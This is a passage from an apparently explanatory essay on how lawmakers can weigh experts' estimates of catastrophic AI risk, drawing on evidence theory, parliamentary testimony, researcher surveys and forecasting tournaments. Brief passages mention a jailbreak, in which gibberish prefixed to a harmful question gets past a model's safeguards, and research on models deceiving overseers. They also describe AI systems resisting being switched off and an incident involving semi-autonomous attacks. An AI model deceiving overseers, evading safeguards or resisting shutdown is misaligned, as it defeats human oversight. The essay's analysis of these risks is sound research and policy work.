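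Belief and Plausibility come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with incomplete knowledge. Belief is the support for a claim, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the support against it. Lohn writes an expert's position as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. The three parts add up to 1, and the other measures follow from them:

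Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two experts could both say that the probability of catastrophe is 25% when one has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe is a matter of chance, like drawing a given suit from a pack of cards. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25, and more research would not change the figure. The second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. If a modest study moved just 0.004 from ignorance to evidence against catastrophe, the second expert's probability would fall from 25% to 12.5%. A policymaker who hears the first expert should decide how much protection a one-in-four risk deserves, while one who hears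 the second has a strong reason to pay for research and choose measures that are easy to change.

Lohn also shows that people with the same Belief can give very different probabilities. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would say 0.1%, and a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would say 25%. They would agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. He doesn't think this describes the groups in the 2023 study, whose reasons suggest that they disagreed about both.

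His formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which is a debatable choice. If the second expert split the 0.996 assigned to ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probability would be 49.9% instead of 25%. When ignorance is this large, the probability depends mostly on the choice of formula.

### Combining experts who disagree

A committee that hears several witnesses may want one overall assessment. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident in a catastrophe and the other 20%. The remaining 85% and 80% could be pure ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen. An analyst who doubts the experts can also discount their estimates. For instance, if the first expert's estimate is read as 15% for a catastrophe and 85% against, an analyst who considers that expert 30% reliable would reduce those figures to 4.5% and 25.5%, and assign the other 70% to ignorance.

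The analyst then multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If neither triplet includes any ignorance, the experts' agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest to total 1. Lohn offers a third method for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

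| What the analyst assumes about the two experts | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Yager or Dempster | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
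| 30% reliable, and both judged the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two starting numbers can produce a Belief of 3% or 32%. The 32% figure arises because each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against, so their cases reinforce each other. Combining their evidence this way makes sense only if it is independent. AI experts' evidence often isn't, so pooling is probably better for most panels of witnesses.

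Lohn acknowledges that no method of combination is always right and that some give paradoxical results. Experts asked for Belief and Plausibility are still attempting "to quantify the unknowable", and they may estimate these less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. Or they may estimate them more accurately, if a witness's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the witness claims. Nobody can check which is the case without a record of many catastrophes to compare the estimates with. Lohn's main aim is to help people think and talk clearly about the risk.

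He also expects that high Plausibility figures may lead governments to take stronger action. Lawmakers should be careful with these figures, because Plausibility is high for any danger that nobody has studied, including invented ones. A high figure can show that experts haven't ruled out a danger, but a case for action also needs some Belief, or at least a cheap remedy.

### Two more questions for every witness

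The part of the proposal that a busy legislator could use tomorrow involves no arithmetic. Lohn would have lawmakers go on asking for probabilities and add two questions:

- How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
- How strong is the evidence that it will not?

Evidence given to a British parliamentary inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, shows what the questions can reveal. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) records testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who warns about AI, and Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models.

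Russell called language models "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence. He thought they still couldn't make and carry out long-term plans, which an AI would seem to need to do to overcome human resistance, and he couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to add this ability. Part of his evidence for the danger was theoretical, and part was an easily checked finding that putting gibberish in front of a harmful question could get round a model's safeguards. This finding supports the claim that control is weak, but it doesn't show that a more capable system would have harmful goals. The lack of long-term planning he described is a good reason to think that the systems of the time could not cause a catastrophe. He had much less evidence about later decades, and his remark about the 20 years was mostly an admission that he didn't know.

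Blunsom told the committee that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". This answers the first question, since he evidently found little evidence of danger, but not the second. He might have had good reasons to think such systems could never be dangerous, or he might only have meant that nobody had shown him they could. With invented numbers, the first reading could be [0.01, 0.9, 0.09], which gives a probability of about 1%, and the second [0.01, 0.09, 0.9], which gives 10%. The committee could usefully have asked whether his reasons also applied to future systems that used a language model as one component. The two men may have disagreed very little about the models that existed at the time.

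### How the House of Lords graded the risk

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence before it published its report in February 2024. It defined existential risk as a global threat to human life and rated the likelihood in words. The committee saw a "remote chance" that such a risk would materialise, and thought it "almost certain" not to do so within three years and "highly likely" not to do so within a decade.

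British intelligence analysts use the same expressions with fixed meanings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives approximate percentages for them, so the committee's view can be roughly converted into numbers.

| The committee's judgement | Percentage for the phrase | Implied chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| "Remote chance", with no date | Up to about 5% | Up to about 5% |
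| "Almost certain" not within three years | About 95% to just under 100% | Up to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not within a decade | About 80% to 90% | About 10% to 20% |

On this reading, the judgements contradict each other, because an event can't be more likely to happen within a decade than to happen at all. The last judgement would also put the committee's estimate in the same range as Hubinger's "above 10%" within a decade, which helped to alarm Congress. The committee almost certainly didn't mean that, since it calls concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary. It may have used "highly likely" to mean "at least highly likely". But a minister who read the report using the official scale could have concluded that the committee put the chance of disaster at one in ten, even though the report was meant to calm people down.

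Under the intelligence guidance, analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. The rating depends on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex and volatile the subject is. This is close to Lohn's distinction between probability and ignorance. The committee's grading did not include a confidence rating. The committee could easily have defended a low one, because it found no consensus on the long-term likelihood of existential risk, and the government's chief scientific adviser had told it that there were no agreed warning signs even for much smaller AI catastrophes.

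Discussion of the report soon left out the qualifications. In a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks". The government replied in May 2024, and Stowell (2024) wrote back that she was pleased it agreed with the committee's assessment of the stakes. When peers debated the report that November, she said that the overall assessment "looks sound" (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that the danger was not imminent but thought it still needed a regulatory response. In the same debate, Lord Strasburger said he was deeply worried about the pace of development without meaningful regulation. Ministers had promised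 binding rules for the most powerful models, but in a UK Parliament debate in January 2026 a speaker complained that the rules had stalled.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report described AI agents that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks. It said research suggested that such abilities did not yet exist, though it would not rule out a sudden leap. The models in OpenAI's July 2026 incident later did both. The incident was far from an existential catastrophe and doesn't prove the grading wrong, but it is a reason to reconsider the ten-year judgement. The three-year judgement runs out in February 2027. If it holds, that will be little evidence of who was right, because most of those who warn of catastrophe didn't expect one by then either.

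## Deciding who counts as an expert and what agreement proves

The House of Lords committee presumably wanted to hear from Russell and Blunsom because both know a great deal about language models. But that knowledge covers only part of what the committee was asking about, which included machines that nobody had built and how companies and governments would behave once those machines existed.

### What an expert on this question would need to know

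Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. Someone who has a reputation for expertise but is mostly wrong about the main questions doesn't qualify. He also allows a weaker sense, in which experts know the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it, even if their own conclusions are wrong. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute meet the weaker standard, but nobody can yet show that they meet the stronger one, because nobody knows which side is right.

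A lawmaker therefore has to look for people whose knowledge is relevant to part of the question, and at least four groups plausibly qualify.

People who build AI systems are the obvious people to ask about capability, because they know what present systems can do and how fast those systems are improving. Those at the leading companies have often used models that outsiders haven't seen. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that such researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape AI's development. Building something also doesn't make a person an expert on how it fails. Yampolskiy notes, for example, that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

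Safety researchers study the claims about goals and control directly, for example by testing whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it. Few other people do this work. The main reason for caution about their views is that people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to choose the job. Much of the theory also concerns systems that don't exist, so nobody has been able to test it properly.

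Superforecasters are practised at turning mixed evidence into a probability. They may also be better placed to notice when specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject. However, they depend on those specialists to explain the technology, and skill at predicting next year's events may not extend to predictions about 2100.

People who study accidents and regulation know how organisations come to ignore warnings and how long governments take to respond. This matters because controlling AI depends on people as well as engineering, and the two groups in the 2023 forecasting study disagreed about how well society would respond. Few AI researchers have any training in this, and legislators probably know more than most of them about how quickly a government can act. But knowledge of institutional failure comes from cases involving reactors, aircraft and banks, and it may not fully apply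 to AI, which, unlike a reactor, might try to evade inspection.

No single qualification covers all four claims in a forecast of catastrophe. A policymaker can reasonably trust an engineer about what AI will be able to do in three years and give little weight to the same engineer's P(doom).

Eminence does not help policymakers much either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while LeCun has put the probability of catastrophe below 1% (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The Turing Award is good evidence that all three understand neural networks, but because they share it, it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

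### Asking thousands of researchers

If three famous people are too few, a lawmaker might ask what the whole field thinks. The best-known attempt to find out is a survey that Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

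Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

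Answers varied widely around the medians. For the first version, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

The last row of the table is also odd. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the answers clearly depended on the wording. The researchers' answers about timing showed a similar gap. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues count such gaps as evidence that their respondents are not accurate forecasters.

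The 5% figure is still decent evidence that a typical AI researcher in 2023 did not rule out catastrophe, even though 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among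 respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence against the suspicion that committed worriers produced the result, but it doesn't show what the 85% who never replied would have said.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed people who had published AI papers. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited (their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey). They considered it a mistake to treat researchers as having special access to the future, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and a separate 4% named alignment and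 control.

This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, though the two seem to conflict. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe could still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The open-ended question measures priorities, and researchers can give a risk low priority while assigning it a probability that a lawmaker would find alarming. A lobbyist on either side could quote one survey accurately and still give a committee the wrong impression of the field.

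Both surveys are also old by the standards of AI. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which pace of progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% said slower and 38% said faster. Opinion may well have moved, but the questions are too different to show by how much.

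### Are the uninformed complacent, or do the worried study safety?

Surveys of AI researchers include both people who have studied the arguments about catastrophe and people who have barely encountered them. Field tried to find out whether familiarity with the arguments affects researchers' views. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses, or about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey.

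Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the theory that capable systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

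The survey respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least worried. One of these concepts was scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. This is plausible, because someone who has never met the argument that a system might resist being switched off has no reason to doubt that the off switch would work. If Field is right, lawmakers should give less weight to reassurance from AI researchers who have not studied safety, however good they are at their own work.

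The other reading of the correlation between knowledge and concern is that worry comes first. People who fear AI read about its dangers and sometimes make a career of studying them, while those who find the idea silly spend their time on something else. The same pattern would appear in a subject with no merit. Most people who know a lot about homeopathy believe in it, but that doesn't show that doctors are sceptical because they haven't read enough about it. Climate scientists also know more about climate change than most people and are more worried about it, but there the evidence they study is the better explanation. The correlation can't show which of these cases AI safety resembles.

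An experiment could give better evidence, and Field included a small one. He gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, then asked for their views again. Three passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had caused it. This is weak evidence against the idea that ignorance is the main problem, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field and only 87 people reached this stage.

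Both readings predict that people who have thought more about the subject will be more worried. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and her colleagues found such a difference, but it was small, and even respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%. Field's correlations are also modest. In his sample, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think catastrophic risks are overstated, and part of that may come from a few safety researchers who were both well informed and very worried.

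Both explanations are probably partly true, which is another reason to test whether witnesses know the material the other side relies on. A sceptic should be able to explain instrumental convergence. Someone who warns of catastrophe should be able to describe how current models are trained, since the safety researchers in Field's sample knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning concepts.

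### What a signature shows

Public statements are easier to grasp than surveys, and one has had more influence than any survey. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI showed British parliamentarians the names of the signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio.

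The statement disproves the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously, since a few dozen well-qualified signatories are enough to do that. It is much less informative about how large the danger is, because it contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it in good conscience, and so could someone who put it at 90%. It also doesn't commit signatories to any policy, so they could oppose every AI bill before Congress without contradicting themselves.

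A list of signatures can't show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out everyone who read the text and decided not to sign, and everyone the organisers never asked. A survey at least records how many people were asked, even if many of them don't reply.

A longer text can show a little more precisely what its signatories agree on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. They said there was a real risk that capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. This is useful evidence that many people inside the companies take loss of control seriously. But they did not say that a slowdown should start now, so a lawmaker can't count all 1,386 as supporters of a pause. The number of signatures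 also doesn't show why each person signed.

Another problem with counting names is that people usually know who has already signed before they decide, and some will have signed because Hinton did.

### When ten experts count as one

Goldman shows exactly how much this matters. Suppose one expert says that a claim is true, and then a second expert agrees. The likelihood ratio for the two opinions together is

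combined ratio = first expert's ratio × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

Both chances in the brackets assume that the first expert has already endorsed the claim. A guru's disciple always agrees, so both chances are 100% and the bracket equals 1. A follower who agrees with the first expert only 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, also adds no evidence, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is 1.

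Suppose a lawmaker starts at a probability of 1%, and ten experts issue the same warning. The first has a likelihood ratio of 2.

| How the other nine reached their view | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a ratio of 2 | 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 | 91% |
| By repeating the first expert | 2 | 2% |
| Mostly by repeating, so that each adds a ratio of 1.1 | 4.7 | 4.5% |

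The same ten statements can justify near certainty or almost no change. Experts who reassure lower the probability. Suppose six experts warn, with a ratio of 2 each, and four reassure, with a ratio of ½ each. If all ten are independent, the combined ratio is 4, which raises the lawmaker's 1% to about 4%. If the six are repeating one source and the four are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × (½)⁴, or ⅛, and the probability falls to about 0.13%, even though more experts warn than reassure. The probability would rise instead if the six were independent and the four were repeating each other, as officials who defend an administration's position often do.

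Goldman describes two ways an expert can be at least partly independent of colleagues. The expert may have separate evidence, as when two laboratories run different experiments. Or the expert may start from a colleague's argument, look hard for flaws the colleague missed and end up agreeing. Scientists criticise each other, so it is fair to assume some independence. But people in one field often share influences, so Goldman rejects the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should assume independence unless they have evidence against it. A lawmaker can ask witnesses what evidence they have gathered themselves and which of their colleagues' arguments they have rejected.

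In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that an opinion which depends on another can still add weight to it, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of judging by how many experts hold each view.

Some cases support Coady. A novice often doesn't know how reliable the first expert is. If nine well-informed colleagues have all chosen to rely on that expert's judgement when they could have relied on someone else's, their choice is evidence that the expert is good, provided they can tell a good expert from a bad one. The lawmaker might reasonably raise the first expert's ratio from 2 to 3 or 4, but nothing in this case justifies a ratio anywhere near 1,024.

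Coady also accepts that Goldman has a point, and explains it using the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people see what others have chosen and follow them even when their own information points the other way. Suppose two diners pick the same restaurant on a hunch. The next diner sees that it is busy and the one next door is empty, so joins them, and soon everybody is eating there. The later diners aren't foolish to follow, but the full room is hardly better evidence than the first two diners' choices.

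Language models give similar estimates of AI risk, but not independently. In November 2026 Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. Newer models agreed with each other even more closely. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models probably learned from the same published writing, including the surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers or similar sources. An aide who checks a committee's briefing by asking five chatbots will probably get five similar answers and should count them as roughly one. If the briefing already quoted the surveys, the chatbots' answers would be a second-hand version of evidence it already contained.

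### When lawmakers follow experts

All this matters only if lawmakers listen to experts, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2022), the political scientist Nathan Lee reports a survey experiment with state and local policymakers across the United States. He showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Republicans and some to Democrats. On average, the policymakers shifted their views towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

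Lee's result is encouraging, but he chose topics on which experts largely agreed, so his participants only had to decide whether to accept the experts' conclusion. A lawmaker considering AI catastrophe has to choose between experts who disagree, and being willing to follow the evidence doesn't help with that. Party loyalty may also have more influence when a field is divided, because a legislator can pick an expert whose view suits them and sincerely believe they are following the science. Lee's experiment did not test for this.

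Lee's work may apply better to the narrower points on which AI researchers do agree. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. In Field's survey, only 17% thought safety work often wastes time and slows important progress. A committee that asked its witnesses about those points separately would be closer to the situation Lee studied than one that asked whether AI will kill everyone.

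## Checking who has been right before

A lawmaker who can't follow an expert's reasoning may still be able to check whether the expert's earlier predictions came true. That is why Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence.

Some people forecast better than others. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes a four-year forecasting contest held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, which beat its rivals, including the intelligence analysts. The top 2% of the volunteers, whom Tetlock and Mellers called superforecasters, did consistently better than the rest. Tetlock concluded that how these people thought, including their readiness to change their minds, mattered more than specialist knowledge.

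Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead. Nobody has a record like that on human extinction, and forecasts of it are very hard to score. Suppose one expert puts the risk over the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a lawmaker finds them equally credible. A safe decade is only 1.11 times as likely on the second expert's forecast as on the first's (0.999 ÷ 0.9), so it should raise the lawmaker's confidence in the second expert from 50% to about 53%. If both experts gave the same figures for every decade, a century of safety would raise it only to 74%. "They said this before and we are still here" is therefore a good reply to someone who was certain of disaster by a given date, but it is weak evidence against someone who said 10%.

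Even a complete set of past results can mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, and everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted earlier tosses. Scientists who moved their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records ended up less accurate overall than scientists who relied only on their own tosses. Their community also became worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few people. Something similar could happen in AI if researchers defer to whoever first foresaw the success of neural networks. Lawmakers who check track records from outside the field don't cause this problem, but the witnesses they hear may all have been affected by it.

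### The 2022 tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock still helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether accuracy on short-range questions could show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

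The 169 participants were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses those two numbers, but a reader's comment beneath it gives a sample of 88 for one of the superforecasters' estimates, which would be impossible if only 80 superforecasters had taken part.

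Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
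3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, whose members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at what the other teams had forecast and made its last changes.

Participants had to explain their forecasts and wrote more than five million words. The organisers could not check in 2022 who was right about 2100, so they rewarded explanations that teammates found useful and accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

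| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Any cause kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humans go extinct from a natural cause, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

In the two rows about AI, "experts" means only the AI specialists. The last row suggests that experts don't exaggerate every small probability, since both groups gave about the same answer when they had a long historical record to work from.

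The AI specialists initially put the chance of extinction from AI at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap in percentage points later halved. Karger didn't want to make much of this, because news about AI safety during those months may have affected the forecasts and the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. The institute's 2023 study, which covered only AI, was little better at resolving the disagreement.

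Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. The experts who remained may therefore have been unusually open to the idea of catastrophe. But some superforecasters refused to take part because they thought the risks were negligible, so the participants' estimate may be higher than superforecasters in general would give. Karger thought the truth might lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates, which is a good reason not to treat the average of 3% and 0.38% as the answer.

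### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

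| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each outcome. Together, the four outcomes favour the view that the experts understood AI progress better, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the ratios would give. Multiplying them assumes that the outcomes were independent, and they weren't. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that one surprise probably explains most of each result.

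Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate only on AI, so a lawmaker can't conclude that specialists are generally the better guides to new technology.

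Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

But individual forecasters, expert or not, did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

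The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that assumes no change will be right about extinction every year until extinction happens, so its past success is not reassuring. A rule that assumes trends will continue partly supports both sides, since it predicts that AI will keep improving quickly, as those who warn expect, and that humanity will keep surviving, as those who reassure expect. The two sides disagree about whether the first trend will end the second, and neither rule can settle that.

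### What the missing correlation means

The institute then checked whether the participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions were more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A lawmaker can use this result to reject both the claim that the tournament's best forecasters thought the danger was small and the claim that they thought it was large. The result does not show whether the danger is small or large, or that forecasting skill is useless for judging it.

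There may have been too little disagreement to test. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed. Similarly, two doctors may disagree about whether a patient will live to 90, yet both expect the patient to be well next week. If the patient is well next week, that doesn't show which doctor to believe. Karger had predicted in 2024 that the accuracy results would be muddled largely for this reason.

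The AI specialists were less wrong about AI and more worried about it, but this doesn't show that they are probably right about extinction, because the four results in the table are about capability and don't test claims about goals, control or severity. The results do weaken any low estimate of the risk that depends on slow progress. The superforecasters said they would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction from AI if human-level or economically transformative AI arrived by 2070. Quadrupling their 0.38% estimate gives about 1.5%, which is still only half the AI specialists' estimate.

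Two other findings from the tournament seem to favour the sceptics. Participants who were better at predicting what others would forecast gave lower estimates of every risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

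That may be true, but people who expect the danger to come from much more powerful systems would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Knowing other people's opinions also doesn't make someone right about AI, and a person who foresaw a danger that everyone else missed might do badly on that measure.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that the world has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The answers may show whether forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years is any more closely related to their views about extinction than their accuracy over two or three, but legislators will have to vote on many AI bills before 2030.

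### Rising expectations since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. Asking the same people the same question again shows whether they now think their earlier answers were wrong, without waiting until 2040.

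In mid-2025 the panel predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) compares those predictions with a second set made in April and May 2026.

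| Average expected level in 2040 | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between them. Their median date for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, superforecasters expected it 14 years later than the experts did. This suggests that the two groups' expectations about the pace of progress no longer explain much of their disagreement about risk, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the panel and the tournament had different members.

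A higher level on Silver's scale means a larger impact, which can be good or bad. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

Progress has since overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. The panel estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. By December the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though not necessarily 80% of the time.

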